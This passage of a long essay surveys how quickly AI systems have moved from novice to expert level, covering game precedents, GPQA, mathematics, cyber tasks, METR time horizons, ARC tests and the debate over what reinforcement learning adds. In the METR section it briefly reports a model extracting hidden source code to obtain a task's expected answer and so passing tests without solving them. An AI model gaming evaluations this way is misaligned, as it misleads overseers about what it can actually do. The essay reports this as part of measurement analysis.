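Each crossing time in the table therefore includes both the wait for a method that can reach expert level and the time that method needs to get there. In Go, the wait took up nearly all of the thirty years. A forecaster who sees a system pass novice level has to estimate the chance that the wait is already over. Suppose that chance is 60%, a capable method needs two years, and otherwise the field will first wait twenty years for one. The average crossing time is then ten years (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 22), which is far from both possible outcomes, 2 and 22 years. An average of historical crossing times has the same problem.

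### Six cases, four of them games

The four games are also not independent tests, because their programs relied on overlapping ideas and on the same few decades of hardware. The timeline for poker looks similar. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* reports that programs took 18 years, from 1997 to 2015, to go from better than average to unbeatable in one two-player form of the game.

The choice of tasks biases the average in both directions. A task enters the table only after machines have reached expert level or close to it, which leaves out the slowest crossings. For example, robots handling everyday objects were still near the bottom of the human range when AI Impacts considered them. The table also leaves out most of the fast crossings Grace mentions. In arithmetic, narrow perceptual tasks and easy board games, machines went from below human level to above it in years instead of decades.

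These cases show that machines don't always cross the human range quickly once they enter it, but they are too few and too alike to give a typical crossing time for a new task. Most are also poor precedents for systems that learn, because only ImageNet and retinopathy had neural networks at both the start and the end of the crossing. ImageNet took 3 years, while retinopathy took 20 and started just below the specialists' level. Data may explain part of the difference. ImageNet contestants had 1.2 million labelled training images from the beginning, whereas large collections of eye photographs became available only after clinics went digital.

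## How fast have language models gone from novice to expert?

Each program in the historical record did one task, while a single language model can answer science questions, write software and prove theorems. Researchers test every important new model on shared sets of questions, so we often know to within a few months when a model passed a given human score. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews these results and gives most weight to those that outsiders graded or audited. Where models overtook experts, they usually went from well below expert level to at least matching it in one to two years.

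Most of these tests have a score for experts but none for novices, so a score "well below expert" doesn't show that a model was at novice level. GPQA, a set of science questions, has both scores, so it gives the clearest measure of how long models took to go from novice to expert.

### Science questions

GPQA consists of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote them so that a web search would not reveal the answers. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who held or were studying for a doctorate in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting mistakes identified in retrospect. The "novices", who were skilled, educated people from outside the field, got 34%, although they spent more than half an hour on the average question and could search the web freely. Guessing would give 25%.

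When the test appeared in late 2023, the best model scored 39%. Epoch AI has run many models on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most of the outsiders got wrong. Each model in the table set a record when it came out.

| Released | Model | Score on GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | GPT-4 | 31% |
| July 2023 | Claude 2 | 35% |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 42% |
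| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 47% |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54% |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 60–62% |
| December 2024 | o1 | 76–77% |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | 87% |

Claude 2 was the first model to beat the outsiders' score of 34%, and o1 was the first to beat the specialists, whichever version of their score is used. The crossing time is therefore 17 months. The starting date is uncertain because the test has only 198 questions, which gives a score near 34% a standard error of more than 3 points. Counting from the release of GPT-4 Turbo, the first model clearly above the outsiders, the crossing time is 13 months.

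However, the human scores come from the full set of questions, while the models' scores come from Diamond. Specialists would probably score above 65% on Diamond, because its questions were chosen for having been answered correctly by specialists. Counting from GPT-4 all the way to Grok 4 would give 25 months.

The best non-reasoning model of September 2024 scored 57%, and in December OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 76%. Unlike in Go, where a change of method ended the long wait, the wait here would have been short even without the new method. GPT-4.5, which was not a reasoning model, scored 69% in February 2025, two months after o1. The new method made more difference against the stricter baseline of 74%, which GPT-4.5 did not reach.

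The crossing time also roughly matches what growth in effective compute would predict. Under the simple model of mistakes described earlier, going from 37% to 61% takes about 90 times the compute. If effective compute grows 15-fold to 50-fold a year, that takes between 14 and 20 months. The agreement may be partly luck, since the model ignores guessing. Still, it suggests why the crossing was so much faster than those in games. Chess programs' computing power grew 38% a year, and at that rate a 90-fold increase would have taken 14 years.

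The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found similar results with open-ended questions. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two private sets of more than 280 questions each, on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory techniques. Experts with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. In 2022 models scored about 40% lower than the biology experts in relative terms, or roughly 23%. A model first outscored them at the beginning of 2024, and by 2025 the best model scored about 61%. The institute gives no score for novices.

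Whether and when language models had overtaken experts at laboratory advice depends on which skill is measured. In mid-2024, models first beat experts at diagnosing failed experiments from written descriptions. When the same sort of advice depended on a photograph, such as one of bacterial colonies in a dish, they remained far below doctoral students until mid-2025. In 2025 they still struggled to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, from start to finish.

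### Mathematics

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems worth seven points each. In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, scored 28 of the 42 points, which is silver-medal standard. Experts first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems needed days of computing. A year later the company's Gemini Deep Think scored 35, an officially certified gold-medal standard. It was given the problems in ordinary language and finished within the contestants' time limit.

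This comparison is only with Olympiad contestants, who are already among the best young mathematicians in their countries, so the one-year improvement from silver to gold covers only a small part of the range of human mathematical ability.

Research mathematics is harder. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of research-level problems. In Epoch AI's runs, GPT-4o solved none of them in late 2024, and GPT-5 solved 25% in August 2025. The hardest part of the collection, Tier 4, came out in July 2025, when the best model scored about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that 14 months later, in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of Tier 4, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

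Models then began to solve problems that no mathematician had solved. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, describes the proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, was also proved that month with AI.

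The expert baseline on an open problem is zero, because everyone who tried to solve it has failed. OpenAI's manuscripts came about 27 months after the silver-medal result, and a gifted contestant usually takes longer than that to go from the olympiad to original research.

A zero baseline also makes the comparison lopsided. Zvi Mowshowitz estimates in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model was given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It made progress on around 9% of them. Some of the rest may have received little human attention, and mathematicians may yet solve some that the model could not. The manuscripts are strong evidence that AI can do work that the best experts had not done, but they don't establish a date by which it was better than the best experts at every part of mathematics. Mathematics also suits machine training unusually well because computers can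 check the answers.

### Cyber tasks

The UK AI Security Institute sorts its computer-security tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them. Apprentice tasks need less than a year, and expert tasks typically need more than ten. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 9% of the apprentice tasks, and by late 2025 the best models averaged 50% of them. Earlier in 2025 the institute tested the first model to complete any expert task.

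Models had therefore solved an expert task while still failing half of the apprentice ones. This would be very strange in a person, since a security specialist with ten years' experience has nearly always mastered the apprentice's work. The levels describe the order in which people learn, and a model that learned from text and trial and error may learn in a different order, just as AlphaGo Zero played strongly before it understood ladders. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from outside security, in which leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but had trouble counting the objects in a picture.

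This makes it hard to define how long language models take to go from novice to expert. If the period ends when they can do their first expert task, it lasted less than two and a half years, even counting from early 2023. If it ends when they can do everything an expert can, they had not finished even the apprentice level by late 2025. Plotting two averages against time would hide this problem, because both would rise smoothly.

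Progress since then has been fast. In December 2026 the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both models had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. However, no defenders were active, and a setup error had given the models extra access.

### How wide were these gaps?

A short crossing time can mean that machines improved quickly or that the test covered a narrow range. Elo points can roughly distinguish the two. If each question is treated as an opponent of fixed strength, one unit of log-odds equals about 174 Elo points.

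After correction for guessing, the outsiders scored 12% on GPQA and the specialists 53%. That gap is about 2.1 units, or 370 points, while a beginner and a world champion at chess are 2,000 points apart. GPQA's range is narrow at both ends, since the outsiders had a search engine and plenty of time, and the specialists still missed a third of the questions. (The true gap is somewhat wider, because averaging over easy and hard questions compresses differences in skill.)

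| Task | Gain in Elo points | Time taken | Points a year | Years to gain 2,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, Claude 2 to o1 | About 460 | 17 months | 320 | 6 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, 5% to 97.6% | About 1,150 | 14 months | 990 | 2 |
| Chess programs, beginner to champion | About 2,100 | 49 years | 43 | 47 |

The Tier 4 figure is the least reliable of the three, because Epoch AI revised the problems between measurements and because a few answers can change the log-odds a lot when scores are near 0% or 100%. Even so, language models appear to have improved many times faster than chess programs did. At the GPQA rate, they would need about six years to cross a range as wide as the one in chess, so the 17-month crossing reflects both the test's narrower range and the models' speed.

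### METR's time horizon

The best models all score near the top on GPQA, so it can no longer distinguish between them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures the length of the tasks that models can complete. This measure, called the time horizon, is usually given for a 50% success rate and has no fixed maximum.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete tasks as quickly as they can. They have about five years' relevant experience on average. The length of a task is normally the geometric mean of the successful times. The model then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

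p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the length of a task, p(t) is the model's chance of completing it, h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a 30-minute task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour one. The horizon describes the difficulty of the work, not how long the model spends on it. Models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

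The first four rows below are from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The last is from Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
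| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. In January 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months and that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

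Even specialists have underestimated this trend. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year and gave a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours, about a working week. Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours in February.

The time horizon gives a rate of improvement if each doubling is about equally hard, but it doesn't show how long models took to go from novice to expert. Professionals set all the task lengths, so the scale has no novice mark, and a long task may need patience more than expertise.

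Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks which take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

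METR's own figures fit this pattern. On its newer tasks, the horizon rose from 5 minutes for GPT-4o to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in about nine months, doubling every 2.6 months. Over the next nine months, up to Claude Opus 4.5, it doubled every 3.7 months. The estimates are too uncertain to prove that the early doublings were easier, but a forecaster who extrapolated from the first nine months alone would have overestimated later progress.

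The horizons are much less certain than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how the analysis treats human completion times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons, however, could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were systematically fast or slow. The doubling time could also change if stronger professionals worked on the harder tasks, but this possibility is untested.

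Long tasks are the main weakness of METR's estimates. When METR released its January estimates, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it used estimated times for the others. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* notes that only five tasks in the suite were designed to take 16 hours or longer. The November update adds longer tasks, but most of their human completion times are also estimates.

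Models can also pass a task without solving it. METR (2026) found GPT-5.6 Sol extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer to one task. Counting such attempts as failures gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, while counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. For that model, the choice of how to score cheating affected the estimate far more than any plausible error in the human times.

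### A human advantage that lasted months

Some tests are designed to measure abilities that people have and machines lack. One is ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation in which the solver has to work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. Human testers succeeded in 62% of 13,405 attempts, with a median time of 2.2 minutes, and essentially every puzzle was solved by at least one person. Frontier models scored under 5% when the test came out in 2025. Using results up to the end of that year, Margondai and colleagues treated such puzzles as one of the more durable human advantages.

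By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8% on it, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

In March 2026, the foundation released a harder test, ARC-AGI-3, in which the player has to discover the rules of an unfamiliar interactive environment by acting in it. At the time, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%. Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard setup and 100% in one adapted for OpenAI's models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% in the standard setup, as Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

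The two ARC tests were designed to address the objection that models passed the experts on GPQA because they had read so much, and would stall on problems where reading doesn't help. Models closed most of the gap with humans in about a year and a half on one test and eight months on the other. These results don't measure the distance from novice to expert, since ordinary people solve the puzzles without training.

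### Biases in the record

Test designers choose problems that current models fail, because a test that every model passes can't show which models are better. Suppose ability rises steadily and designers replace each solved test with one aimed at models two years ahead. Models will then take about two years to go from novice to expert on each test, however wide the range of human ability is. The "one to two years" in the record may therefore partly reflect how far ahead designers aim.

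GPQA is less exposed to this than FrontierMath or ARC, because its designers selected the hardest questions by how people performed. But it still had to be difficult enough to be worth publishing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out that a test can compare models only while their scores are in the middle of its range, and that models pass through this stage quickly. So scores on a single test rise fast partly because its questions are similar in difficulty. Measuring a wide range of ability takes several tests with human scores on each, which is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* puts the cost of creating GPQA at about $100,000.

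As with the older tasks, the record is missing the slowest transitions from novice to expert. For example, robots succeeded at only 12% of real household tasks, according to figures Margondai and colleagues cite from Stanford's 2026 AI Index.

Errors in a test can also hide when models pass expert performance. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects on which GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. According to Understanding AI, about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. Frontier models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, and their scores would look the same whether they had stopped improving or become far better than any expert.

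The most common worry is that test questions leak into training data. Margondai and colleagues describe evidence of this from SWE-bench, which asks models to fix real bugs in public software. Given only the bug report, models could name the faulty file far more often in projects used by the test than in other projects, which suggests that the models remembered the test's projects. Leaked solutions and weak checks may have inflated some success rates severalfold.

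Leakage of test questions into training data can't explain all of these results. The olympiad problems were new in 2025, the UK AI Security Institute keeps its biology and chemistry questions private, and no training data contained proofs of problems that nobody had solved. These results agree with those from tests more prone to leakage. An inflated score may make a model appear to reach expert level on a particular test several months before it did, but expert performance was within reach in each of these cases.

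Weak human baselines can mislead just as badly. In one study of 304 difficult medical cases, a system built around language models diagnosed at least 80% correctly, compared with an average of 20% for 21 physicians. The physicians were generalists and could not use search engines or consult colleagues. As with ImageNet, a fairer test of the best people might have shown that AI overtook them later.

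Some fields hardly appear in the record. Epoch AI was not tracking robotics or biology in its collection when it published the GPQA scores above, and there is no equivalent of GPQA for managing a hospital or negotiating a treaty. This omission probably makes models seem to improve faster than they do in general, because the fields with the best records are likely to be the ones where models improve fastest. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can verify an answer. Automatic checking makes a skill easy to test and also gives developers a reward to train on.

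## Does learning from human examples stop at human level?

Imitation learning rewards a network for copying people's mistakes as well as their successes. If chess beginners usually blunder in some position, a perfect imitator of beginners will blunder there just as often. Some people therefore expect a language model to stop improving near the level of its examples, because more compute would only make it copy them more exactly.

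The available examples make the problem worse. Expert writing is much scarcer than ordinary writing because the best people in any field are few and have limited time to write. Experts also publish their results more often than the thinking behind them. Published proofs rarely include the failed attempts, so a network trained on them learns little about how mathematicians find proofs.

One defender of Yudkowsky's diagram used this argument in 2025 to explain why AI was taking years to cross the human range. On this account, language models quickly reached roughly human level because anyone can collect a huge sample of ordinary writing from the internet, but progress then slowed because a similar sample of highly skilled thinking is very hard to collect.

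A critic replied that measured progress had not slowed. METR's time horizon kept growing after GPT-4, if anything a little faster, even though developers were no longer scaling up imitation as rapidly. The defender called this the wrong comparison, because a model goes from random output to roughly human level within one training run without anyone contributing new ideas, whereas each later advance needed more human research.

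The critic was counting calendar time, which is what matters for predicting when machines will surpass the experts, and METR's later figures support the critic. But those figures include the effects of reinforcement learning, so they don't show how well a network can perform through imitation alone.

### Outvoting the mistakes

A copy of many people can be better than any one of them. Suppose five chess players each have a 60% chance of finding the better of two moves, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least three of them find it is

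10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

A majority of 25 such players would be right 85% of the time, and a majority of 101 would be right 98% of the time.

The right answer can win with far fewer votes when there are many possible wrong ones. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, simulated 100 experts who each knew only 20% of a set of invented facts and held random false beliefs about the rest. On a typical question, about 20 experts agreed on the right answer, while the other 80 were spread across many wrong ones. A network trained on their combined writing answered more than 80% of the questions correctly.

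An imitating network can take the vote without being programmed to do so. It gives each possible move a probability that reflects how often people chose it. A setting called the temperature, τ, then raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If three moves have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, and a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 78%, 20% and 2%. At a temperature near zero, the network almost always plays the most popular move.

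In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved that lowering the temperature is essential for outperforming the best expert in a simple setting where all the experts contribute equally to every position. At a temperature of 1, the network plays like a randomly chosen expert, so its average result can't exceed that of the best one, but at a low temperature it can.

The researchers tested the idea with about a billion games from the chess site Lichess. They trained three networks only on games by players rated up to 1,000, 1,300 and 1,500 respectively. The training data gave each game as plain text, without a board, the rules or the players' ratings. They then rated each network from 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish. A network lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

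At a temperature of 0.001, the networks with caps of 1,000 and 1,300 both reached a rating of about 1,500. This put the 1,000-cap network nearly 500 points above the strongest players it had learned from, enough to score about 95% against them. Lowering the temperature raised the network's chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. Most of the benefit came from a minority of positions, which fits the idea that the vote removes occasional blunders.

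The network with a cap of 1,500 did not surpass its examples. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the players it learned from were too alike. A player rated 1,000 may resemble a 1,500 player who makes random mistakes, which other players' votes cancel out. Players rated 1,500 seem to share more weaknesses, and a vote can't correct a mistake that most of the voters make. The researchers found that players' moves in common positions became less varied as the cap rose. This fits their explanation, but three networks are too few to establish the cause.

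If the pattern holds elsewhere, averaging helps most at the bottom of the human range. It could take a system past novices with little effort and then stop helping well before expert level, as it did here, some 1,300 points short of a world champion. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors isn't evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't.

### Knowledge that no one person has

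Imitation can also combine what different people know. In a second experiment, Abreu and colleagues divided their invented facts into 5,000 subjects and gave each simulated expert only 1% or 10% of the whole. With enough experts, the network answered almost every question correctly, as long as the experts wrote mainly about what they knew. When they wrote more often about other subjects, the network's accuracy fell, because common misconceptions could outnumber the informed answers.

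This explains how a chatbot can discuss both cryptography and international law competently, but it does less to help a model overtake specialists. A model that only matches the best chemists in chemistry and the best lawyers in law would outscore everyone on a test of both subjects without beating either group in its own field.

To go further, a model has to connect facts that no single person knew together. Suppose one expert knows who wrote a book, and another knows where that writer was born. Neither can say where the author of the book was born. On questions like this, the network scored 34%, compared with 20% for simple guessing rules. When it wrote out the intermediate fact first, its score rose above 60%. The longer reasoning helped because it split the question into two parts, each of which one of the experts could answer. The experiment used a small model and invented facts, and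 the paper notes that its framework leaves out the discovery of new skills.

An imitator also has advantages that don't depend on skill. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, point out that a system which only imitates human thinking could still outperform people, because many copies of it can run at once and exchange information quickly. A thousand copies of a competent programmer might finish a project before the best programmer alive, though they might also all get stuck on the same step.

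### Finding better examples

The quality of the examples limits imitation, so another way past that limit is to use better examples. AlphaGo Zero got them from its own search, and chess networks can get them from another program. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* used Stockfish, which plays far better than any person, to evaluate the moves in 10 million games, then trained networks on the resulting 15 billion data points. The largest network learned to judge moves in new positions quite accurately and could solve difficult chess puzzles without searching.

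A language model can improve by training on its own answers if a program can check them. In rejection fine-tuning, the model attempts a problem many times, the program discards the wrong answers, and the model trains on the rest. This replaces scarce expert writing with the model's own correct answers, but it can only use solutions the model has already found.

### What does reinforcement learning add?

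Reinforcement learning also starts from the model's own attempts, and researchers disagree about whether it teaches language models anything new. They usually compare a model before this stage, called the base model, with the same model afterwards, and allow each several tries per problem. If the chance of success on one try is p, the chance of at least one success in k independent tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

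A base model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries. If training raises its success rate on a single try to 90%, its chance of success within 256 tries rises much less, because it was already high. If the base model catches up with the trained model when both get many tries, training has probably made an existing ability more reliable.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better on the first try, but the base models overtook them when both had more tries. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 tries. In one training run, the single-try score rose from 26% to 42% while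 the share of problems solved within 256 tries fell, as the model became more consistent and less varied. By contrast, training a small model to imitate a stronger one let it solve more problems at every number of tries.

Other experiments suggest that little may need to change for a model to improve. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared a base model with its trained version on 120 hard competition problems. The base model solved 10.0% on one try and the trained one 19.3%. They then let the base model write, but substituted the trained model's preferred word or word fragment wherever the two disagreed, about 4% of the time. This hybrid solved 18.4%, recovering nine tenths of the improvement. Just making the base model begin with "Alright" recovered about a third. Still, a few substitutions can redirect everything that follows, and the hybrid's answers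 were nearly twice as long as the base model's.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports on 29 school-level problems that one model solved only after training, though the base model could solve all of them within 64 tries. In a separate run, another 2,000 steps of training raised accuracy from 30% to 41%, which the paper presents as a modest but real gain in reasoning.

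### The case that it teaches new skills

One objection to the many-tries test is that a wrong argument sometimes reaches the right answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counted an answer only if the reasoning was also correct, and found that trained models then did better than base models at every number of tries. But lucky guesses can't explain all of the base model's correct answers. Yue and colleagues read its solutions to the 25 hardest school problems it had solved, and found at least one valid argument for 24 of them. They saw the same pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

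Stronger evidence for new skills comes from artificial tasks, where researchers know exactly what the model has seen. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model several ways to transform a string of letters, one at a time. Reinforcement learning then taught it to apply one transformation to the result of another, after which it could chain more transformations than it had practised chaining. Training the model to predict text from the same data did not produce this ability. In their summary of the work, Yuan and colleagues report that reinforcement learning on single transformations did not teach the model to combine them either.

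In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) observed a model developing new methods during reinforcement learning. The model learned rules for replacing groups of letters, such as turning "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a". Reducing "bae" to "a" takes two steps, first to "bc" and then to "a". The hard problems needed more steps than the model had room to write, so it could solve them only with shortcuts, such as going straight from "bae" to "a". The base model solved none of the 32 hardest problems in 1,024 tries each. After reinforcement learning, the model could reliably solve such problems within 16 tries.

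The shortcuts became common only after about 5,000 rounds of training and overtook the original rules at around 12,500. A shorter experiment would have shown only that the model got better at using the old rules. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first but then levelled off. It trained the model to copy every step in a successful attempt, including invalid steps that happened to do no harm. Reinforcement learning also compared successes with failures on the same problem, which discouraged steps that appeared more often in the failures. The main result also held for a language model with 4 billion parameters that simplified logic circuits.

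*KARL* (2026) studies a more practical task, searching for information over many steps. After three rounds of reinforcement learning, the trained model did better with two tries than its base model did with sixteen. The base model might have caught up if given hundreds of tries, so this is weaker evidence of a new ability than the letter puzzles provide.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught some models to solve disguised arithmetic problems by working forwards, some by working backwards, and some by either method at random. Reinforcement learning took the models that knew both methods to at least 95%, mainly because they learned which method suited which problem. Models that knew only one levelled off at 50% to 60%, and none invented the other method. Some models also chained more steps together, but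 the researchers class this as an improvement to an existing strategy. Yuan and colleagues would call it a new skill, and point out that people also learn many skills by combining old ones.

Models can't always combine the skills they learn. In *OMEGA* (2025), a test of mathematical reasoning, reinforcement learning greatly improved individual skills, but models usually failed when a problem needed two of them together. Accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that required a new kind of solution.

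### The first success

The base model's success rate before training helps reconcile these results. Reinforcement learning on final answers has nothing to strengthen until an attempt earns a reward. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model has a 20% chance of getting each one right. It will succeed about once in ten million tries. If imitation first raises the chance to 60% a step, it will succeed about once in 165 tries, which is often enough for reinforcement learning to begin.

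When a program plays Go against itself, one side wins every game, so even random play produces successes to learn from. But a language model can fail every attempt at a problem, and then it learns nothing from that problem. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that in the worst case, any method that learns only from final results may need exponentially many attempts to improve much on its base model.

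*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) shows how much a few examples can help. Qu taught three small models to perform two operations on five-digit strings almost perfectly, then tested them on problems that needed both. None solved any test problem in 64 tries, and two of the models still solved none after reinforcement learning. When Qu first showed one of those two models 100 worked examples of the combination, it solved 6% of the problems on a single try, and reinforcement learning then raised this to 45%.

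The third model improved from zero to 48% without any such examples. Before reinforcement learning, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once, which was apparently enough to start from. A forecaster who looked only at its initial test score would have wrongly concluded that further training was pointless.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, found a similar boundary by controlling everything a small model learned. The model first learned by imitation from arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations. On these problems, reinforcement learning improved its success rate on the first try but not within 128 tries, as Yue and colleagues had found on ordinary tests. Practice on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, improved its success rate within 128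 tries by as much as 42%. It even helped with problems of 15 to 20 operations, where the base model had almost always failed. Developers could repeat this process, moving to harder problems as the old ones become easy.

In the same study, reinforcement learning carried a skill over to a new setting when 1% of the imitation data came from that setting, but failed when 0.1% or less did. Scarce expert data may therefore be less of an obstacle than the objection implies, because a field might need only enough to produce the first successes. However, the study used small models and artificial problems, and nobody has measured how much expert data medicine or law would require.

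### Whose limit?

Even if Yue and colleagues are right, the limit they describe is set by the base model, and their results don't show that it is at human level. A base model that finds a superhuman solution once in a thousand tries could become superhuman if training makes it find that solution reliably. Greater reliability could also take a system from novice to expert on an ordinary test, since much of the difference between an expert and a beginner who is occasionally right is that the expert is right nine times in ten.

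The open problems that AI systems solved in late 2026 had no human solutions to copy, so some mix of imitation, reinforcement learning and long reasoning took these systems past the human examples. We can't tell from the proofs how much each contributed.

David Silver and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, made the general case for relying less on imitation in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argued that developers had used, or soon would use, most of the human data that could improve a strong system, and that this data can't include theorems and technologies no one has discovered yet. They also objected to having people grade a system's proposals, because people may reject good ideas they don't understand. They proposed that systems instead act over long periods and learn from measured results, such as an exam score or a person's resting heart rate.

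Their example was AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning. A proof checker can grade that many attempts with little effort, which is rarely possible when grading depends on heart rates or exam results. Still, Yue and colleagues, who are on the sceptical side of the dispute, recommend a similar direction. They suggest that reinforcement learning might yet produce new kinds of reasoning if models explored more and interacted with an environment over many steps.

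## What happens where feedback is slow, costly or disputed?

AlphaGo Zero could learn from nothing because Go offers unusually good conditions for practice. Few jobs offer all five of these:

- Go has exact rules, so a program can work out what each move leads to and search ahead. Where a system has to guess the consequences, its errors add up. If it predicts each step correctly 99% of the time, it gets a 50-step plan entirely right only 61% of the time.
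- A computer can simulate the game perfectly. A practice game is the same as a real one, whereas a robot that practises in a simulated kitchen may come to rely on the simulator's mistakes.
- The result is clear. Quanta Magazine (2018) contrasts AlphaZero's goal of winning at chess with the goal of a self-driving car, which is much harder to define.
- In self-play, the opponent is always equally strong. An attempt with a 50% chance of success gives one bit of information, while an attempt with a 1% chance gives 0.08 bits on average.
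- Repetition costs almost nothing.

Unreliable feedback slows learning because improvements take more trials to detect. Suppose a judge picks the wrong winner 30% of the time. An improvement that raises the true win rate from 50% to 55% will seem to raise it only to 52%. Because the measured difference is 2.5 times smaller, detecting it takes about 6.25 times as many trials as with a judge who makes no errors. If the judge is wrong 40% of the time, it takes 25 times as many. More trials help only if the errors are random. If the judge always prefers longer answers, more trials will just teach the system to write longer answers.

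Exact rules may be the easiest of the five conditions to do without. MuZero, DeepMind's 2019 successor to AlphaZero, searched using a model of each game that it had learned itself, and played Go, chess and shogi about as well as AlphaZero. But it still needed the other four conditions, including a great many games with clear results.

### What a trial costs

The time needed for practice is roughly

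time = N × d / m

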